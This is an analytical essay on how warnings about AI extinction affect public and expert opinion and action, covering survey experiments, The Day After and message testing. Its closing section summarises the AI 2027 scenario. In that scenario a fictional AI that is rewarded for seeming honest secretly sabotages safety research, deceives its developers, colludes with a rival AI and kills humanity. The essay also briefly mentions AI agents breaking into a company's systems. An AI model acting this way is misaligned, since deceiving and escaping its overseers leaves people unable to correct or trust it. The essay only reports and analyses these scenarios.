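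Those factors compare the Doomsday readers with themselves before reading. Because Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, their published averages also allow a comparison with people who read the neutral articles about language models:

| Average answer on a five-step scale | Doomsday readers | Their change | Change among readers of neutral articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
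| AI is good for society | 2.25 to 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.13 | −0.53 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 to 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 to 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.35 | +0.21 |

Agreement with the statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, because the statements were stronger in the second survey. Before reading, participants judged mild claims, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The slight drop for the Doomsday packet in the first two columns is therefore not evidence that it reassured people. Agreement fell least among those who had read the warnings, and by a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap of 0.21 only about once in 40 tries. The statements about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, so comparing with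 other readers is more reliable there too.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Agreement with the statements on control fell by 0.72 among people who had read about recommendation systems, and using them as the baseline would make the packet's effect almost three times as large. Reading about how Netflix picks films probably makes machines that resist being switched off seem farfetched. The language-model articles are a fairer baseline because they cover the same technology as the warnings, though the comprehension test removed 16% of that group and only 3% of the Doomsday readers.

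The packet had no clear effect on other opinions. The average answer about whether AI will replace human workers did not change. The share who expected AI to put human experts out of a job rose by about nine percentage points, but the group was too small for this to be convincing evidence of an effect. The packet also did not clearly change whom people blame when AI causes harm. Readers had become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing in particular, rather than giving more alarmed answers to every question.

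Hou and colleagues did not ask for a probability of extinction. Their packet combined an argument, a famous scientist's change of mind and a story about blackmail, so the design can't show which part worked. Their conclusion that substance matters more than style also may not hold for styles they didn't test, since replacing "thinks" with "processes" is a much smaller change than turning an argument into a story with dates and characters.

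### A vivid scenario for experts

Field compared a scenario with an argument by having AI experts rate the same nine statements before and after a randomly chosen reading. The readings included Stuart Russell's argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario, and part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that mostly discusses technologies other than AI. The baseline reading was a *Wired* article about preventing the malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

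Experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but none of the differences were statistically significant. People who read Aschenbrenner responded much like people who read *Wired*. Field takes this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews, and suggests that they may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs.

The sample was too small to support that. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Suppose answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, which is typical of Field's data, and that people's answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of about 0.76. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point, the size of the effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, each group would need

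*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 0.76 / 0.25)² ≈ 145 people.

With 22 participants per group, Field could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 points or more. The result is evidence against a dramatic effect on experts, but Field could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on the general public.

The 24 people who left the survey may also have skewed the results. Some probably ran out of time, but experts who found the passage silly had more reason to quit than those who found it interesting. If some quit for that reason, the remaining sample was easier to persuade than the full one, and its opinions still didn't change much.

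Field's participants also rated how plausible and convincing their passage was, and Russell's received the highest ratings. Their written objections give some idea of why a scenario might put experts off. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and pointed out that the same reasoning, applied to computer chips, would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A third had an unrelated complaint, that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI.

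Field's and Hou's studies differ in too many ways besides their participants to establish that warnings work on the public but not on experts. Hou's participants read three articles and spent 38 minutes on the whole task, while Field's read one excerpt that was meant to take less than five minutes. The two groups also answered different questions. A proper test would give experts and the public the same text and include many more experts than Field could find.

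### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand, including that language models may understand human values relatively well because they learn from human writing.

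Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people they could match across both polls, the mean estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so their estimates are conditional on this assumption. Someone who expects governments to step in would give a lower overall number.

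The median rose from 50% to 70%, which looks like a much bigger change than the one in the mean because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay in one range or jump to another. The paper counts an answer of "40–60%" as 50% and "60–80%" as 70%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%.

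There was no control group, and a speaker who has spent years making this argument helped analyze whether it worked. The lack of a control group is the more serious problem. Not much else can have happened to the audience in an hour, but people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Some people also give a different answer when asked the same question again. Those random changes should roughly cancel out, but politeness would shift the results toward the speaker's view.

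People who left early could also distort the result. Of the 129 who answered the first poll, 40 do not appear in the second. If those 40 had been unmoved, the average rise for the full group would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If they left because they found the talk unconvincing, the average rise could be lower still.

Estimates rose most among the 15 people who said they had known little about the subject. They raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the other eight did not change theirs.

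Well-informed people could show this pattern without being stubborn, because someone who has already taken an argument into account should not change their mind when they hear it again. The same explanation, rather than defensiveness, could apply to Field's experts.

The rise in newcomers' estimates is harder to assess. Before the talk, people who knew little about the debate gave similar estimates to people who knew a lot. About an hour later, after the talk, the newcomers' estimates were higher than the others', and they had also gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have heard a strong case and not yet heard the best replies, in which case their estimates should fall as they learn more. It is also possible that the newcomers were right to raise their estimates and that the others had grown used to the danger.

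Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which weakens the whole comparison. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might well have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who learned nothing new might have raised their rating to "a great deal". That would produce some of the same pattern even if actual prior knowledge made no difference.

### Articles and videos

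The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, had already run similar tests on people who had not chosen to attend an event. Its *Paper Summary* describes the first study, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten news articles or videos in December 2022. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

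That rise is almost the same as the one at Harvard in percentage points, but much larger relative to where people started. The average grew by half, compared with about an eighth at Harvard. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, and women's estimates rose 4.3 points more than men's.

The group also reports that "awareness" increased in 40% of participants on average, meaning that they moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it after first leaving it out. This measure can only make the articles and videos look effective, because it counts everyone who moved AI up and treats those who moved it down the same as those who left it in place. A warning that made people answer at random would score well above zero. The change in the average estimate is more informative because rises and falls can cancel out.

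These tests also lacked a control group. Participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI, read or watched something about it, and then estimated it again, so they could easily guess which direction the researchers hoped for. Hoes and Gilardi avoided part of this problem by including a comparison group that had read nothing. They found a smaller effect, although a rating of capability can't be compared exactly with a percentage.

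In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and reported the results in *AI X-risk in the News*. The average estimate rose for all seven. An article in *Time* by Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down, raised it the most, by 11 points. A Fox News article and another article in *Time* raised it the least, by about 4 points each. The group suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, since over 80% of viewers or readers had some trust in CNN or *The Economist* and fewer than two-thirds had any in Fox News. But a Fox News video raised estimates by about 8 points, as did the item from *The Economist*.

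Only 50 people saw each item, which is too few to rank the items. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 4 points for each average and about 6 for the difference between two items. On that assumption, Yudkowsky's article probably raised estimates more than the weakest items did. It is unclear whether it raised them more than the CNN or CNBC items, which raised them by 9 points.

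### Which warnings persuade whom

An informal survey by Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested short written arguments separately. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the arguments that raised people's p(doom) most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast or people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower, and the argument that experts are worried, which campaigners often use, ranked last.

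Most takeover scenarios are about a dangerous new agent. If the ranking is reliable, a story in which companies and governments lose control by moving too fast might persuade more people than one in which a machine plots against them. The ranking may not be reliable, because participants found all the arguments about equally compelling, including one that served as a control.

The weak result for expert opinion seems to conflict with Field, whose participants preferred the passage by a famous expert, Russell. But Russell gave reasons in that passage. Telling people only that he is worried is a different message, and it works only on those who already trust people like him. In the first round of Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings that relied on the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Liberals are also the group whose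 concern about extinction rose in YouGov's polls between 2023 and 2026. To be convinced, people who distrust the messenger may need to hear from someone else, or to see an event they can judge for themselves.

None of these studies compared the p(doom) of members of the public given a scenario with that of others given a plain argument for the same conclusion. The psychology of detailed stories suggests that the scenario would raise it more. Field's small sample of experts showed no sign of this, but experts may be unusually resistant to stories about their own field.

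### Whether the change lasts

All of these studies measured responses in the same sitting as the warning or at the end of the same event. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not contact its own participants again. If half of its 6.8-point rise lasted, the figure would be about 17%, compared with 13.5% before the warning. Field lists the lack of a follow-up as a limitation, and Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure over time could have effects their single session missed.

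Outside the laboratory, people forget what they read, hear replies to it, and come across new warnings. These can weaken or strengthen a warning's effect, so a measurement taken after five minutes could overstate or understate the effect after a year. Researchers could follow up the online studies fairly easily by inviting the same Prolific users back a month later. They would need to invite the control group too, since a month of news about AI could change everyone's answers.

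The Observatory's two rounds suggest that opinion may also shift quickly without an experiment. The share of participants who named AI among three possible causes of human extinction, before seeing any warning, was 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT became famous, and in March thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The samples are not fully comparable, because the first included Dutch people and the second did not.

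The share of Americans who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, which suggests that concern can stop rising. If every article and video had permanently raised concern by as much as these experiments measured, that share should have kept growing. Either most people rarely see a full-length warning or the effect wears off. Pew's question is also too general to capture every change in beliefs about extinction.

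## Films, message tests and whether warnings lead to action

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In surveys from the early 1980s, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, and 77% wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and concluded that "most people do nothing." Most had never signed a petition, written to a politician or given money to a campaign.

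The few who became antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than everyone else. They differed more in how much they thought about nuclear war, typically several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists also thought nuclear war was likely, but believed it was survivable and not preventable, so they stored food and built shelters. People's ideas about what would work therefore seem to matter at least as much as their fear in what they do. These are correlations, though, and taking part in a campaign may make people feel more capable of changing things.

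### What a nuclear war film changed

On November 20, 1983, the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze had obtained advance copies and organized viewing parties to recruit new members. Conservatives warned of "ignorant public hysteria". Both sides expected the film to lead viewers to act.

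*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey from the evening the film was broadcast, with 510 interviews before it and 418 after. Support for a nuclear freeze did not change, nor did opinions on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. With samples of that size, the survey could have missed a shift of less than about 6.5 points, but not a mass conversion to the freeze movement.

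One answer did change. After the film, 58% of people declined to say whether Ronald Reagan or Walter Mondale, who was running to replace him, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, up from 47% before it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan and that neither side had predicted.

More than a dozen other studies also found no effect on policy preferences. Fiske points out that support for a freeze was already high and that the film didn't discuss policy. The film did make people more pessimistic about what would follow a nuclear war, including food supplies, medical care and their own chances of survival. For several weeks, people also thought about nuclear war more often. Even people who hadn't watched the film did so, so the news coverage probably caused much of the effect.

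A television news program interviewed two families with opposite opinions on disarmament. They agreed that the film opposed nuclear deterrence, but one family called it propaganda and the other called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Each became more convinced of what it already believed.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found larger effects. People were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. But they had less faith that their own actions would help prevent a war, and less desire to survive one. Their estimates of the probability of war also changed. Adams found no such change, and Fiske's review lists both these estimates and faith in political action as unaffected.

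Timing may explain part of this disagreement. Adams's first interviews came after weeks of publicity, so the baseline already included any change the publicity had caused. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and could measure more of that change. But a longer gap between measurements also gives other news more time to affect opinion, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

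If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film made people more willing to act but weakened their belief that action could work. That belief was what most clearly set activists apart.

### From intention to action

There is little evidence that viewers acted on the film. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly supportive, or one for every 100,000 viewers. The White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to the government. Some viewers called an antinuclear phone line or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, which is destroyed in the film. The movement's largest crowds came well before the film, when hundreds of thousands marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

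Campaigners noticed the problem too. Mohr (1985), in *Peace Movement Needs To Empower People, Not Just Educate them*, wrote that films about nuclear war had increased support for disarmament but had not drawn many people into the peace movement. In a 1984 poll, 87% of Canadians supported a multilateral nuclear freeze, so persuading more of them would have achieved little.

Popular accounts give the film much more credit. Dawkins (2021), in *The Pragmatic Interplay Between Media and Political Policy*, writes that it increased letter-writing and voting, though the before-and-after studies found no surge in letters to the government. Overpeck does quote a student who planned to vote for the first time in 1984, partly because of the film. But Reagan won 49 of the 50 states that year against Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze. The economy had a lot to do with that result, so the film may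 still have changed some votes, but there is little sign of a large antinuclear vote.

The claim that the film influenced Reagan is harder to dismiss, because surveys of viewers can't rule out an effect on one powerful man. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, credits the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, with a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Mental Floss mentions long-standing speculation that the film helped lead to the arms treaty Reagan signed in 1987. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film had left him "greatly depressed".

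Even so, Reagan first responded by speeding up research on missile defense, and he went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe. Arms talks did not resume for more than a year. Other events that autumn could also have frightened him, including a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a nuclear attack. The same fear can also lead to very different policies, as it did when freeze campaigners sought fewer weapons and Reagan sought a missile shield. A president who fears superintelligence might ban it or decide that America has to build it first.

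### Killer robots on screen

Films about machines attacking people have appeared over many years, so their influence is harder to measure than that of a single broadcast in 1983. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested part of this influence by asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They described the results on the political science website Good Authority. Half of the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half answered those questions last. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

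Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition further. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned films, and most gave moral or practical reasons for keeping people in charge of decisions to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans fear the weapons themselves rather than the campaigners' label for them.

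People who like science fiction may differ in other ways, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition doesn't prove that films caused it. The experiment also can't measure the influence of decades of such films on everyone, because a reminder of *The Terminator* should have little effect on people who already think of it whenever robots come up. Carpenter adds that the phrase "killer robots" seems to affect media coverage of the campaign to ban such weapons. If so, the phrase could make the issue more prominent without changing anyone's opinion, much as the coverage of *The Day After* did.

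The best evidence on how people use these films comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, and about a third (about 20 people) used a film as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 said they liked science fiction, so the influence of such films isn't limited to fans. Descriptions of good futures tended to be short and vague, such as better healthcare.

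The students thought milder versions of the problems in the films might be real, but they usually did not treat the films as predictions. This fits the research on the availability heuristic. The interviews can't show how much the films raised anyone's estimate, because there was no group of students who had grown up without the films.

Many of the 25 scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues worried more about what the films leave out. They argued that stories about rogue machines rarely show the programmers and operators, which hides who is responsible when a system does harm. They also thought that superintelligence distracts people from more pressing issues, and almost all of them considered it a subject for fiction. In 2020, one called human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction" than a realistic prospect. The forecasting record since then makes such confidence look misplaced.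 The complaint about responsibility holds up better because it applies however capable the machines become.

### A problem people rank low

Whether people act on a warning also depends on how many other problems seem more urgent. For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand safer AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below societal problems including war, unemployment, climate change and mental health. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

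These answers conflict less than they seem to, because someone who fears losing their job to AI can reasonably choose unemployment as the more important problem, which lowers AI's rank. In a follow-up survey in Sweden, the think tank Futurion (2026) found that people considered war and crime the biggest problems and expected AI to make both worse. A ranking that treats AI as a separate issue misses such concerns, but it shows how few people would put AI first when they vote or decide which petition to sign.

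AI has since climbed quickly in one American ranking of issues, but in 2026 it was still in the bottom half, and few voters put it among their top concerns.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation.

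The method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from giving every message a high score, as many people do with ratings. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Suppose the messages are about jobs, children, bioweapons and extinction, and someone picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. Those two choices establish the order in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of children and bioweapons unknown.

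Each person answered 15 questions and saw each message 3.3 times on average, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores around zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well and were the most consistent. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

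Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its average a lot. The mental health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. A better message about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, though probably not to the level of the jobs theme.

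### Whether extinction is a poor theme for campaigns

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead, which they hope will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that Americans in October 2025 found messages on those subjects more compelling than the three about extinction.

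The scores are relative, so one of the themes had to come last. If a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition, an extinction message that people found less compelling could rank the same whether it would persuade 10% or nobody. The test also had no neutral message, so it can't show whether any of the 18 messages would work better than a plain request to sign.

Respondents also only said what would move them to act. After *The Day After*, intentions rose without much visible change in political action. Jobs, the theme that did best, could show the same gap. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message that does well in tests can therefore lead people to retrain instead of taking political action.

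An average also doesn't show much about the small minority who do most of the work in a campaign. In a hypothetical example, perhaps 50 of 1,000 people who read about jobs would sign a petition. Perhaps only 20 would sign if they read about extinction, but five of those might volunteer every week for years. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that warnings of mortal danger moved today's AI safety community to act. They consider that community unusual, and Fiske's antinuclear activists were unusual too.

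Trippenbach and colleagues also give psychological reasons for avoiding the theme. People dislike reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI warnings. *The Day After* fits the first reason poorly, since more than half of American adults chose to watch a film about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues respond that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made such destruction part of living memory, which may explain why people watched and worried. They also say the film succeeded in mobilizing the public, but Schofield and Pavelchak, whom they cite, found stronger intentions to act rather than widespread action.

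Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite approach and put everyone's death in the title of their book. Trippenbach and colleagues single out that wording as likely to make people defensive. The choice of message depends partly on what a campaign wants. Anger about chatbots and children could lead to mandatory testing and independent audits, which would also help with more dangerous systems. But it could just as easily lead to age limits and parental controls, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit. Anger about jobs could lead to retraining programs. Neither gives politicians much reason to ban superintelligence, so a campaign for a ban will probably have to explain the danger eventually, even if it starts with another issue.

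The test also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that AI takeover was too remote from people's experience to move them, but campaigners can now point to a real case. That might make messages about losing control more persuasive, although the break-in affected few people personally.

A campaign could measure behavior directly by sending randomly chosen people different messages with the same petition and counting the signatures. If 2% signed after one message and 1% after another, the campaign would need about 2,300 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting who attended a meeting three months later would be a harder and more useful test.

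## The AI 2027 scenario and how it was received

In April 2025, five authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, the United States and China come close to war, and, in one of two endings, almost everyone dies in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Unlike de Garis's artilect war, the story began in the present and contained many numbers, so readers could start checking it within months.

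### The story

AI 2027 centers on an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because each such system helps it build the next one sooner. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means the company improves its methods as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

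| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder running as 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, which now does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | about 50 |

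AI 2027 attributes half of AI progress to better methods and half to growth in computing power. The multiplier applies only to methods, while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

In the scenario, China starts merging its companies' AI research in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August 2027, the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers, while hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

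Agent-4's training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, which is easier to check than being honest. It develops a drive to continue its research and gain influence, and has no concern for people. It secretly holds back the safety research that might expose it. OpenBrain's researchers find suggestive evidence of this but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to *The New York Times* in October 2027. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

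In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government and persuades the military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries arm themselves, then make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a single, jointly designed one, but the real agreement is between the two AIs. In mid-2030, their joint successor kills almost all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

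In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then builds less capable systems that reason in English, so people can read what they are planning. To keep OpenBrain ahead, the President effectively closes its American rivals' projects and sells it most of their computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, war is averted and poverty disappears. But the AI takes its orders from a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, few of them elected. In a video about the sequel, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

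De Garis expected billions of people to die in a war over whether to build superintelligent machines. That war never starts in AI 2027, and in the scenario's race ending, a peace treaty leaves humanity defenseless against AI.

### How the authors wrote it and what they meant by 2027

The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which they found harder to write, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, informed the story, and more than 100 people gave feedback. The authors also published supporting forecasts on timelines, the speed of later progress, computing power, security and the goals AI systems might develop. The blogger Scott Alexander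 rewrote the text in a livelier style.

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It anticipated models that reason step by step in text, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He got many other things wrong, and he left the story unfinished. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the promised sequel.

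One good forecast is limited evidence of skill, because many people write about the future of AI and a few will do well by luck. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would look less accurate than the 2021 post. In its roundup of early reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project joked that it was "basically giving money away" to him. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so only someone at least 89% confident should take his side of the bet.

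The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but they did not think AGI was more likely than not to arrive by then. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland) gives their median dates as 2028 to 2035. A forecaster might, for example, give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and less in each later year. The most likely year would be 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year would be only 20%, and the median would be 2030.

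One reason for the difference is that a story usually includes only events its author thinks are likely. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening and delaying AI. None of them belongs in the most likely story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one delays AI is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario made only of likely steps therefore tends to show AI developing too fast.

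In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario had a footnote from the start noting that the authors' medians were later than the story's dates. Many readers evidently missed it, and in November 2025 the authors added an explanation to the introduction.

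### The audience

Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and 166,000 had watched a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Kokotajlo appeared on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, so the story reached people who seldom share news sources. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions have read it, including Vice President JD Vance.

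These figures measure how many people came across the story, not how many believed it. Someone can visit the website without reaching either ending, and people who watched a video may never have seen the footnote about the date. Vance read the scenario, but that doesn't mean he agreed with it, and his administration has mostly sided with the AI industry. Even the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave the most prominent endorsement, recommended the scenario as a way to "notice important questions" and added that nobody has a crystal ball.

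### The attack on the timeline model

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It concerned the computer model the authors had published to support their predicted date for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

The model starts from METR's figures for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which the authors put at 15 minutes with 80% success. They gave roughly 40% of their probability to steady exponential growth, in which the length keeps doubling at regular intervals. They gave another 40% or so to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take

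4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total stays below 45 months however many doublings are added, so on this curve AI can do tasks of any length within four years, wherever it starts. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a task that takes a person ten years. Reaching it from 15-minute tasks takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Reaching it from 15-*nanosecond* tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter, takes about 52 doublings, or just under 45 months, which is only eight months longer.

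Peter Johnson, who had noticed this earlier, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. When he started the whole simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the median date moved to 2035 because the simulation also included the slower curve, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

The authors replied that they meant the curve to describe recent trends, so it would not apply to a sloth, and that they had relied more on a second model. That is a reasonable defense of the curve as a short-term approximation. But nearly everything depended on the 10% figure, which the authors had treated as certain and titotal found little justification for.

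Lifland checked titotal's draft for errors and agreed to revise the write-up. The team dropped an argument for faster growth that titotal had shown pointed the other way, and admitted that a graph they had shared on Twitter didn't represent the model well. A July 2025 update moved the forecast's median a year and a half later, and the team has since replaced the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their latest revision, says that the first version of the replacement still had "huge weaknesses". The replacement also relied on METR's measurements, and people disagreed strongly about how much the growth would speed up, which was largely titotal's point.

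Titotal also suspected that the scenario had spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. The suspicion has some basis. At publication, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he had added time for possible unknown mistakes. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. This reflects well on his judgement, but it means the authors' real forecasts depended on judgement much more than the code and graphs suggested.

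The model had flaws, but AI progress since then has been closer to the scenario than to most other forecasts. Anyone who read titotal's critique as a reason to expect slow progress would have been misled.

### Whether progress could be that fast

Other critics accepted that AI might become a superhuman coder but doubted that it would then become superintelligent within nine months, as the scenario describes. Steve Newman pointed out that AI 2027 estimated people working without AI would need about a hundred years to make that advance. Compressing a century into about a year requires almost every part of the work to speed up. If 5% of the work had to go at the old pace, that part alone would take five years. Even 1% would take a year. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

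The authors endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that if an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, no task has to go at human speed. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a real bottleneck. But he thought that the best researchers may already get ten times as much out of the same computing power as typical ones, and that AI might do a hundred times better still.

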